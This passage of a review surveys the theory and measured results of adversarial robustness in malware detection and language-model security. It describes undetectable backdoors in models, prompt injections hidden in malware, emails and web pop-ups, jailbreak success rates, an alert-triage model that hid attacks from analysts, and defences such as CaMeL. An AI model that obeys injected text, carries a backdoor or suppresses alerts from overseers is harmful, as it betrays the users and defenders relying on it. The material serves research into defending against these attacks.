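Assuming covariate shift, in which the meaning of each set of features stays fixed, does not help, because no old app had these features and so their meaning has not changed in either case. Similarity between old and new inputs is not enough either. For example, a detector might judge files only by whether they exceed some size. If all of last year's files had an even number of bytes and all of this year's have an odd number, the two years can still cover the same range of sizes. If large files were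 malicious and small ones benign last year, and the reverse is true this year, a detector trained on last year's files is wrong about every new one, even though no exact size has changed its meaning.

Ben David and colleagues also examined a common remedy, giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new data. They found pairs of tasks that a learner cannot tell apart, yet reweighting greatly improves the result on one and ruins it on the other.

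The theorem applies only to learners with no new labels, so obtaining some avoids the limit, and DREBIN's results on Android apps suggest that a few help a lot. Unlabelled data can also help when the assumptions are strong enough. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, describes settings in which a learner needs very large samples, but most of the examples can be unlabelled and come from the new distribution.

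### Abstaining is nearly as hard as classifying

Rejecting altered inputs looks easier than labelling them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that it is not much easier. Take a model that labels ordinary inputs correctly and, for any change up to a distance ε, either gives the right label or abstains. Anyone with enough computing power can turn it into a model that never abstains and is right for changes up to ε/2:

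1. If the original model gives a label, return it.
2. If it abstains, search all inputs within ε/2 for one that it does label, and return that label.

Suppose an attacker moves an input by at most ε/2. The search covers every point within ε/2 of the altered input, so it will find one that the model labels, because the original input is such a point. Any point it finds is also within ε of the original, where the model never gives a wrong label, so the answer is right. Error-correcting codes work the same way, so a code that can detect ten errors can correct five.

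The search is far too slow for practical use, so the theorem does not rule out an abstaining model that needs little compute. But the new model needs no more training data than the old one, which makes the theorem a useful check on published claims. In Tramèr's example, an abstaining model has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of 8/255. This would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 4/255, but the best result without extra data was about 79%. Of 14 published defences that rely on abstention, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Later tests broke many of them.

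The proof assumes that distance is the same in both directions, so it does not directly apply to an attacker who can add to a program but not remove anything from it. In that case, the search may not be able to reach the original.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone hired to train a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the model's answers will reveal, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The model behaves normally unless an input carries a valid signature, which only the trainer can produce. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the model differs from an honestly trained one. For certain kinds of network, under other cryptographic assumptions, inspecting every parameter does not reveal the backdoor either.

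Testing cannot prove that a purchased model is robust. The model might withstand every attack the buyer tries, even though its trainer can evade it by slightly changing any input.

This theorem concerns a dishonest trainer, so a vendor that trains its own detector needs to worry about poisoned data instead. A buyer can partly defend against a backdoor without finding it by using randomised smoothing, whose certificates hold for any underlying model, including one from a dishonest trainer. These certificates cover only small changes to the input, and a trigger can be larger.

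### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies often use a smaller, faster model to screen the prompts sent to a large language model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The result relies on a cryptographic assumption and on the gap in computing power between the filter and the model.

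The theorem shows that such a language model can exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that theirs may behave in a contrived way. They reply that security flaws which once looked artificial have later led to real thefts. That is a fair warning, but the theorem does not show how often a filter fails on any model that people use. Like Cohen's theorem, it rules out a guarantee for every case, but a filter could still stop most harmful prompts.

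The theorem does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. But such a filter needs about as much computation as the model, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted model. They also proved a separate limit for filters that check the model's answers, which holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. In this second setting, neither the filter nor the model has direct access to the standard that determines which answers are harmful.

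### What theory does allow

The positive theorems use the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. For example, rules that flag a file when its score exceeds a threshold have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single file either way, but given two files, they can never flag the one with the lower score and pass the one with the higher score.

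Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) that any set of rules with finite VC dimension can be learned robustly. Whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make, some method gets arbitrarily close to the lowest robust risk of any rule in the set, given enough examples. The method learns many rules from small parts of the training data and combines them until their majority vote is right on every permitted version of the training examples, as far as the rules allow. Only a few examples determine the vote, so it cannot just have memorised the rest.

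"Improperly" means that the result is a vote and may not be one of the original rules. For some sets of rules, every method that must pick a single rule fails, however much data it has, which is a reason to prefer combinations of models.

The theorem is compatible with all the negative ones. It guarantees only that the learner will match the best rule in the set, which may itself be easy to evade. It sets no bound on computing time, and the number of examples required in the original proof can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Later work, including *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), has sought better rates.

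Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, dropped the limit on the attacker's changes. The learner receives n labelled examples and a batch of n new, unlabelled inputs, which an attacker may have chosen in any way. The learner may abstain on any of these new inputs. The method trains a model on the labelled data, then looks for another rule that agrees with the model on that data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It abstains on the inputs where the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no such rule.

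Two rules fit last year's data equally well but give different labels to the apps that call a new function, so the method sets these apps aside. Ben David and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because the learner no longer has to guess. Tramèr's theorem does not apply directly, because the attacker has to choose the inputs before the learner decides which to reject.

The method accepts and mislabels at most a share of roughly √(d/n) of new inputs, and rejects at most roughly the same share of ordinary inputs, where d is the VC dimension and constants and logarithms are left out. The guarantee assumes that a single rule in the set correctly labels both old and new inputs, so it does not cover real drift.

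This guarantee is weak for malware detection because malicious files are rare. With d = 100 and n = 1,000,000, both limits are about 1%. A company scanning a million files a day might have to check 10,000 ordinary files by hand each day. If only 100 of the million are malicious, the method could accept all 100 as benign and still meet its guarantee. Lowering both limits to 0.01% would take 10,000 times as much data, and the method could still accept all 100 malicious files.

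### Which limits bind a real detector

The hardest limits to escape come from missing information. If two situations produce the same data but require different answers, no method can be right in both. The defender needs new information, such as a label, a feature or a reason to trust whoever trained the model.

| Limit | Condition | Does it bind a malware detector? |
|---|---|---|
| No perfect detector | The defender demands zero errors | Yes, but defenders can accept some errors |
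| Malware with benign features | The attacker can copy those features exactly | Yes, until the defender finds a new feature |
| Drift without labels | New inputs differ from old ones in unknown ways | Yes, until the defender buys labels |
| Undetectable backdoors | The trainer is dishonest and signatures are secure | Yes, for models trained by outsiders |
| Concentration of measure | Inputs spread widely | Unknown; it explains little of the weakness on images |
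| More data for robustness | Many weak features that take any value | In part, and unlabelled files may be enough |
| Computational hardness | Inputs contain cryptography | Yes for encrypted malware, until it runs |
| Abstention as hard as classification | Changes work equally well in both directions | In part, since attackers often can only add |
| Weak prompt filters | The guarded model is of a special kind | Not a malware limit; unknown for deployed language models |

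Cohen's theorem covers every change that a malware author could make, but it rules out only a perfect detector. The concentration theorems quantify robust risk, but for data that differ greatly from real programs. So no one has proved that it is impossible to build a detector that misses only one in a thousand altered malicious programs and raises few false alarms.

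## Do language models make detection more robust?

In one collection of sandbox recordings, the word "Spotify" appeared only in malware. *Trident* points out that a conventional detector would learn to treat the word as a sign of malware, while a language model has enough general knowledge to connect it with a music service. Language models might therefore avoid many such mistakes and lose less accuracy as malware changes. But they also read whatever text an attacker has put in a file, email or web page, and whether anyone can defend them against such text is a separate question from whether they detect attacks better.

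### Trident: detection rules from a language model

Trident, a malware detector published in May 2026, takes a majority vote of three parts:

- A series of decision trees examines static features, much like the EMBER2024 model.
- A set of rules checks a report of what the program did in a sandbox. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rules.
- Gemini reads the report and gives its own verdict, but only when the other two parts disagree.

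Gemini raised too many false alarms to detect malware on its own. On 500 malicious and 500 benign reports, it caught 96.2% of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the benign programs. In one case, Gemini flagged a program partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings, which 2.3% of benign programs did.

The developers therefore had Gemini turn what it flagged as suspicious into rules they could test. It wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious programs. The developers discarded any rule that matched one of 7,006 benign programs, missed the program it came from or failed to run properly. That left 8,648 rules, which they grouped into 2,396 clusters because many described the same behaviour. A program that matches no rule gets a benign vote, and one that matches more than six clusters gets a malicious vote. Anything in between counts as uncertain.

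The data came from BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from 2019 and 2020, and included sandbox reports for about 91,000 of them. The developers trained each detector on the first month and tested it on the next twelve:

| Detector | Malware caught | Benign programs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Decision trees, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% |
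| Rules, with Gemini deciding uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% |

Trident's F1 was 0.975 at the start and end of the year, while the decision trees' F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91. In the last month, the trees missed 15.3% of the malware from families they had trained on, while the rules with Gemini's help missed 3.4%. For new families, the trees missed 27.0% and the rules with Gemini's help missed 16.8%. Malware authors can change a file's contents more easily than they can find a new way to do the same harm.

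The 0.03% false positive rate is uncertain because it represents only about ten benign test programs. Gemini's training data may also have included information about the BODMAS malware, since the collection is several years older than the model. To check this, the developers repeated the experiment with malware from 2026. The new rules caught 93.9% of 589 malicious programs that were not used to write them, so memorization probably doesn't explain the earlier detection rate. But the training and test malware came from the same year, so this check provides little evidence about drift. It also included no new benign programs, so it could not measure false positives on current software.

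Trident also needs a sandbox report for every file, which can take five minutes or more to produce. Most of the malware the rules missed had very short reports because it crashed or hid its behaviour in the sandbox.

### Other malware, network traffic and alerts

*AsmRAG* (2026) describes a language model detector that compares a program's code with known code that works in a similar way. Its F1 fell by 1.7 points between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, while a detector using EMBER features lost 4.3 points.

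A change of data source can harm detection more than the passage of time. The detector in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) performed steadily over nine months of BODMAS without retraining, but with the same thresholds it missed about half the malware in another collection. Its scores still ranked malicious files above benign ones, so new thresholds should help, but choosing them requires labelled files from the new source. Like Gemini, this detector's language model is newer than the malware in the test.

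Language models have less of an advantage when the input is a table of numbers. *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (2026) found that decision trees clearly outperformed a language model at detecting intrusions in 5G mobile networks, and ran much faster. That result comes from one dataset and one type of language model.

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) compared decision trees with RoBERTa, a small language model that read each connection's features as text. The two performed about equally well on the network they were trained on. On a different network, the trees' F1 was 15 points higher, and RoBERTa wrongly flagged 78% of benign traffic. But when the researchers altered attack traffic to evade detection, RoBERTa's F1 was about 17 points higher against medium-strength attacks. Atif and Ali think this advantage may come from the feature names, which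 RoBERTa received and the trees did not.

Companies can also use a language model to decide which alerts an analyst sees. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulation of a large technology company. The model removed 90% of the false alarms it processed. It also closed every alert for 31–44% of the attacks it processed, so no analyst would have learned of them. When attackers wrote innocent explanations into log fields they controlled, the model hid more attacks.

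In Canale's simulation, further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct verdicts, made a small model worse. Before this training, the model closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not trained on. Afterwards, it closed between 43% and 86% of them in six separate runs. A simulation by one researcher is limited evidence about real companies, but the model got worse even though the simulated logs were unusually complete.

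### Text that attackers write for the detector

A web page can contain text that visitors cannot see but a language model can read. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) shows that criminals could use such text to make a phishing detector misclassify a page, and proposes a defence that reduced the attack's success.

The developer's instructions to the model matter too. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested whether language models that handle email could recognise phishing. With the worst instructions the researchers found, the models failed more than 97% of the time. People fall for roughly 9–20% of simulated phishing emails, but it is unfair to the models to compare their worst case with a human average.

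In 2025, the security company Check Point found a malicious program containing text meant to override the instructions of a language model analysing it. According to *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026), the model detected the attempt and did not comply.

Choi and colleagues took 35 malicious programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified and added text that the programs never used. Direct orders to call the file benign didn't change any verdicts, but a false, coherent explanation of the program's suspicious features made Gemini call 30 of the 35 benign.

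Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, never classified an altered file as benign. However, they gave verdicts weaker than "malicious" for 25 and 15 of the 35 files, respectively, which could move those files down an analyst's queue. Some of these weaker verdicts may not be due to the attack, because Choi and colleagues selected the files based on Gemini's original verdicts, not those of the other two models.

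Gemini classified 29 of the 35 files as benign in a fresh run without a warning, and 15 when the researchers warned it that attackers control the text in a file. Windows Defender, which doesn't interpret text, also failed to detect 10 of the 39 programs it had detected before they were altered.

### Why prompt injection does not fit the old definitions

Calculating robust risk requires defining the set of permitted changes to an input, A(x), and what counts as an error. For a malware detector, A(x) is huge, but an error is simple to define. For a language model acting as an agent, both are hard to define.

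Suppose an assistant reads an email that asks the recipient to forward an invoice to the accounts department. If the user told the assistant to deal with the email, forwarding the invoice is correct. If the user asked only for a summary, an assistant that forwards the invoice has obeyed an injected instruction. The email and the action are the same in both cases, so whether the action is an error depends on the user's intention.

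The attacker's changes also have no natural limit, since the sender can write anything in the email. The model receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of text. It has no reliable way to tell which part to obey, as Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) explain in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*.

This makes methods designed for small changes hard to apply. PGD needs a loss to increase and a set of permitted inputs to project back onto. A certificate covering changes to any ten words would guarantee nothing about an email the attacker wrote from scratch.

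### Is research on defending language models making progress?

In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that these difficulties have made the whole field worse off. A decade of work on small changes to images left even that simple problem largely unsolved. Researchers have now moved to problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate, so Rando and colleagues fear that another decade of work may produce little.

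The attacker's goal in prompt injection is often clear, such as making an agent send an email, but measuring success takes a realistic environment with working tools, which is expensive to build. Finding the strongest attacks is also difficult. Text consists of separate words, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient in small steps, and people have often found better attacks than automated searches have. Defenders therefore train models mostly against known attacks. This may be changing, because OpenAI now trains an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

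Evaluation is less reliable too. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, but the judge can make mistakes and is also vulnerable to attack. A defence that contains a filter similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same attacks as the judge. Companies also update their models without announcement, so other researchers cannot repeat earlier experiments.

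Rando and colleagues discuss four objections, including some researchers' view that the field only looks worse because it now studies real attackers instead of toy problems. Researchers could have kept artificial limits, such as a cap on attack length, but mostly chose not to.

Others expect jailbreaks (prompts that make a model produce content it is supposed to refuse) to be easier to prevent than errors on images. They argue that a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas whether it should answer "cat" depends on the picture. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful question into several that look harmless.

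A more practical objection is that filters and other safeguards around the model could make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that these safeguards protect users, but worry that outsiders cannot properly test a complicated, secret system.

Rando and colleagues grant that newer models may resist typical attacks better, but see hardly any improvement against the strongest ones. That is a narrower claim than the one in their full title, that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress". They want researchers to state whether a paper aims to expose a real weakness or to advance understanding and, if the aim is understanding, to study small, precisely defined problems.

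### Retests of defences in 2026

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* that adaptive testing defeated twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in October 2025. In November 2026, they reported a similar test of defences for agents that use websites on a person's behalf.

The attacker in this test controls a pop-up on a page the agent visits. They know how the defence works but not its parameters, and can revise the pop-up for up to ten rounds using the defence's responses. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent completed a harmful action, such as downloading a file or typing into a fake sign-in page. The average success rate was 91.87% against ten defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and 91.99% against eleven set-ups for agents that also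 receive information from the page's code.

The difficulty is partly that the screenshot lacks information. The pop-ups looked like ordinary notices, and the screenshot did not show the address behind the button. A defence that examines only the screenshot has the same problem as a detector whose features cannot separate some malware from ordinary programs.

Bayoumi and colleagues tested defences against jailbreaks on two small open models. Their layered defence marks the user's text as data, reminds the model of its safety rules and then has the model review its own answer in a separate context. They first used a fixed list of 300 harmful requests, then a second language model that could try ten times for each request. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

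| Defence | Attacks that succeed, fixed list | Attacks that succeed, ten tries | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 9.6% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.8% |
| Marking the user's text as data | 20.3% | 56.7% | 12.4% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 19.6% |

The harmless requests were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rates would be lower in ordinary use. On the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, the layered defence raised the refusal rate from 8.0% to 25.6%.

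Most of the attacker's gain came from repeated tries, and little came from seeing the model's replies. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who could not see the replies got past the layered defence on 41. If each try had an independent 9.7% chance of success, at least one of ten tries would succeed 64% of the time. The actual rate was lower, presumably because the model refuses some requests much more consistently than others.

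An earlier version of the layered defence used a classifier to pick out risky prompts and protected the model only against those. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and these accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The requests it missed were ordinary text and used none of the cryptography in Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters.

Companies' own tests show more favourable results, but these vary greatly with the setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 injection attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

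The Decoder reports that no attack on the later Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be about 2%. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions. Attacks hidden in web pages, files or other material succeeded 3.77% of the time. Hidden attacks are the greater concern for a detector, because any input it reads may come from an attacker.

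These figures support the view that newer models resist typical attacks better. Zhang and colleagues' 92% is not directly comparable, because they tested different agents and rewrote their attacks for each defence.

### Do larger models or longer reasoning help?

Size alone does not reliably predict how well a model resists prompt injection. In *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded less often on the larger of two Llama models (22.0% against 29.9%) and the larger of two Gemma models (13.8% against 18.7%), but more often on the Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters than on the one with 14 billion (25.7% against 20.9%). An explicit warning made more difference than size, cutting the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% in tests of defences, but those attacks were not adapted to the warning.

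*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Every model failed at times, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Here too, capability mattered less than the model's family and how its developer had trained it. Deliberate training can therefore help, and OpenAI credits new training methods with making GPT-6 Astra significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol.

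Larger models can even be easier to mislead. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three sizes of a model that rates the quality of answers. Inserting sentences to distort the rating worked better on larger models, although the middle-sized one was generally the hardest to fool.

*Bigger Is Safer* (2026), by contrast, found that larger models tolerated more false labels when learning a task from examples in the prompt. This threat resembles poisoning more than prompt injection, because the attacker corrupts examples instead of adding instructions. Size also helped the spam classifiers trained against attacks in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*.

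The evidence for longer reasoning is somewhat better. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two of OpenAI's early reasoning models more time to reason before answering. In many of the tests, though with important exceptions, the share of attacks that succeeded fell towards zero without any training against those attacks. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning generally helped open models resist prompt injection too, but made little difference to how they handled harmful requests. Attackers also succeeded 78.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning switched on.

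Reasoning cannot easily make up for misreading the input. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, it consistently solved 97.5% of mathematical and symbolic tasks, up from 55.1%, but only 69.9% of vision tasks, up from 66.8%. An agent that relies on screenshots may therefore gain less from reasoning than one that reads text.

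Kelly and colleagues measured reliability with no attacker present. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, while people answered 90.8% of a subset correctly. The researchers then counted a group of four closely related questions as passed only if a model answered every question correctly on all four tries. The same five models passed 86% of the groups on average. A model that is right 97% of the time would pass only 61% if it made its errors at random, so the errors must be concentrated in certain questions.

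Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the models should do better on ordinary tasks. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it got wrong only sometimes. An attacker could exploit either kind of weakness by reusing an input that always works or resubmitting one that works occasionally.

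## What can the rest of the system guarantee when the model cannot?

A company that cannot prevent its model's mistakes can still limit the damage they do. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies should rely on ordinary safeguards for this and put off building robust models.

They support the argument with a simple model of costs. A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy lost by making it robust, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and k is the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary error. Every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the robust model is the better choice if

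z < kpA / (1 − p + kp)

If the non-robust model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and a successful attack costs the same as an ordinary error, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the limit rises to almost 48 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude. For example, a bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad.

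The conclusion therefore depends heavily on p and k, and the paper sets p by judgment. It puts p close to zero for poisoning and white-box attacks, partly because few such attacks are on record, though successful attacks often go unrecorded. Its estimate that robust training takes 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation also looks high now, since GreedyBlock hardened a malware detector in 11 days of computing without lowering its detection rate.

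### Eight known cases

Raff and colleagues then reviewed eight cases, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, and asked what would have prevented each one:

| Case | What happened | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Text from trusted software hid malware | A robust model |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers copied the model from leaked scores | None, since other layers still worked |
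| Chinese tax office | Thieves passed a face check with stolen photos and deepfakes, and took $77 million | Fingerprints, or keys issued in person |
| Face recognition service | A configuration error exposed its data and code | Offline storage of the original data; a robust model as a second defence |
| Patch worn on a hat | A printed pattern defeated face recognition | Cropping, or a human check |
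| Voice login | A sound played during speech fooled the model | Accepting only registered devices |
| Translation service | Researchers copied it for one pair of languages | None, since a full copy would take too much work |
| Web search | Google accused Bing of copying its results | None |

The tax office case is the only one in which criminals stole money, and a better face recognition model was not the obvious remedy. The conclusion about Proofpoint is less convincing because it relies on the company's own response.

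Cylance's product is the closest example of the kind of detector that most needs protection. Home users could buy it, so anyone could take it apart and test files against it in private. Raff and colleagues considered a robust model one of the few workable remedies in that situation. They also recommended robust models for governments, banks, and companies whose models are built into other companies' products.

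Ordinary safeguards are also a weak defense when attacks are numerous or their effects are permanent. A spammer who sends a million messages can profit even if few get through, and detecting ransomware after it has encrypted files does not recover them.

### Two layers that each miss 10%

The most common safeguard is another detector. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of malware, and the software blocks a file if either one flags it. Out of 1,000 malicious files, the first detector misses 100. If the second makes its errors independently, it misses 10 of those 100, and 1% of the malware gets through. If it misses exactly the same files as the first, all 100 get through, or 10% of the malware.

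Most real pairs will be somewhere in between. If each detector misses a share m and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

share missed by both = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 10% and ρ = 0.5, this is 5.5%.

Detectors that learn from the same labels or similar features tend to make the same errors, which is also why transfer attacks work. When detectors run in sequence, the later ones receive the files that were difficult for the earlier ones, as in Kaya and colleagues' study of behavioural detectors. An attacker who can test against both layers will also keep changing a file until it passes both. False alarms add up too, so two detectors with false positive rates of 0.1% each can together flag up to 0.2% of benign files.

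The code that joins the layers can be a weakness too. Evtimov and colleagues attacked their organisation's products with full access and often found the flaw in the logic that combined several models' outputs. For example, if one model fails to reject an invalid input, the next has to process data it was not built for. Improving each model's accuracy does not fix this. Similarly, Gmail sent a malicious PDF to the wrong scanner because its file type was misidentified.

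Evtimov and colleagues recommend layers that use different kinds of input, since an attacker then has to fool all of them with one object. For video, they suggest comparing successive frames, because physical objects designed to fool a model often worked in some frames and failed in others. Sudden changes in the model's output could therefore reveal an attack.

### Limits, secrets and people

Evtimov and colleagues report that even attackers who knew every detail of a system seldom succeeded on their first attempt. They therefore suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the system closes an account after five failures, an attacker succeeds about 10% of the time with one account and about half the time with seven. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account, which is why Raff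 and colleagues suggest asking for a credit card or a cryptographic key. The limit does not help against an attacker who can test inputs on a private copy of the system.

Secrecy also slows attackers, and Evtimov and colleagues observed that designers of learned systems prefer to hide the details for this reason. But hiding a whole design keeps independent experts from finding its faults. They can still look for faults if the only secret is something small and replaceable, like the key in Gmail's defence.

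People can catch some of what detectors miss, but they can check very few files. An average company can check an estimated 80 files a day, so a detector that sets aside 0.1% of a million daily files for review creates more than 12 days of work every day. An attacker could add to that work by sending harmless files that look suspicious.

Raff and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions, which puts an upper limit on p. If analysts find no attacks among 1,000 inputs, they can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 0.3% of the total. That limit is loose for malware. Confirming that attacks are below 0.01% would take about 30,000 checks, or more than a year at 80 a day.

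One proposed defense against poisoning is to digitally sign each training example together with its label. Any later change to either would invalidate the signature, and the owner could return to an earlier, clean version of the data. This protects stored data but not data from a public threat feed, where a file is poisoned before anyone signs it.

All these measures aim to raise the attacker's costs. Evtimov and colleagues take this aim from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, which treats the effort needed to defeat a system as a measure of its security. But an attacker may profit from the same attack many times. Spending $50,000 to prepare an attack makes no sense against one victim worth $1,000, but it does if the same file gets past the antivirus software of 100 such victims. Regular retraining helps by shortening the time an attack works. But Evtimov and colleagues found that other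 software often depended on a model's exact outputs, which made the model slow to replace. They had more success leaving the model unchanged and surrounding it with separate defences that engineers could update quickly.

### Keeping instructions apart from data

Stronger guarantees are possible for prompt injection, because a developer can control what a language model is able to do after reading an attacker's text. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes its parts:

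1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, listing the steps to take.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes every call to a tool, such as the one that sends email.
3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a date or a summary.
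4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Before a tool acts, it checks those labels against security rules.

If a user asks only for a summary of an email, the program has steps for reading, summarising and displaying it, but none for forwarding. If the email contains an order to forward an invoice, the order may completely fool the quarantined model, but the program still won't forward anything.

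The planner fixes which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions, before any untrusted text arrives. These limits hold whatever wording the attacker tries, so nobody has to list the permitted changes to the email. But the quarantined model can still return a false summary. If the user asks the assistant to pay the invoice, the attacker can supply the account number. A rule can use the labels to forbid payments to an account number that came from an email unless the user confirms it. Someone has to write that rule, and a user who has to confirm too many actions may stop reading the requests.

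*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that systems that track data in this way often relax their own guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers need to examine those exceptions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a machine-checked definition of security for such systems. Under this definition, an agent is secure if prompt injection reveals nothing about the user's data that a reference agent would not also reveal. At least for leaks, this removes the need to judge whether each action matches the user's intention.

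### What the separation costs

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the simulated office tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The loss is small partly because the planner can predict what the tools in these tasks will return. Planning is much harder when the next step depends on what the agent finds, as when it operates a computer through the screen.

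Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted the design to this harder setting. The planner never sees the screen, so it has to write a branch for everything that might appear there. An average plan had 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo. The results were mixed:

| Agent | Tasks | Unprotected | Protected, first attempt | Protected, several attempts |
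|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 that it solved unprotected | 100% | 28% | 57% (five) |
| UI-TARS, a small open model | All 369 | 24.4% | 22.0% | 29.0% (three) |

Foerster and colleagues emphasise the results for several attempts, which count a task as solved if any attempt works. A user would need some way to recognise the right one. The small model lost little on its first attempt, probably because a much more capable model did the planning. This loss may shrink as planners improve, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents that exchange messages, also predicts this.

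The guarantee is also weaker for an agent that works by clicking on a screen. A rule can limit who receives an email, but a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning, so Foerster and colleagues did not use such rules for clicks. An attacker can then steer the agent along a branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. For example, many plans include a step that closes a cookie notice if one appears. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website.

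The researchers tried two cross-checks. The first compared the model's answer with the page's code, which stopped the fake notice in simple advertisements but not in more elaborate ones. The second used independent models to check the answer. An advertisement whose pixels the researchers had altered using gradients got past this check, even at a setting that raised many false alarms. The attack made the first model give a plausible reason and coordinates, so the checking models did not flag it. The two layers failed together, as in the 10% case of the toy example.

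### Proofs about the software around the model

CaMeL's guarantee holds only if the interpreter has no bugs. Since the interpreter is ordinary software, someone could prove that it works, and such proofs have recently become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

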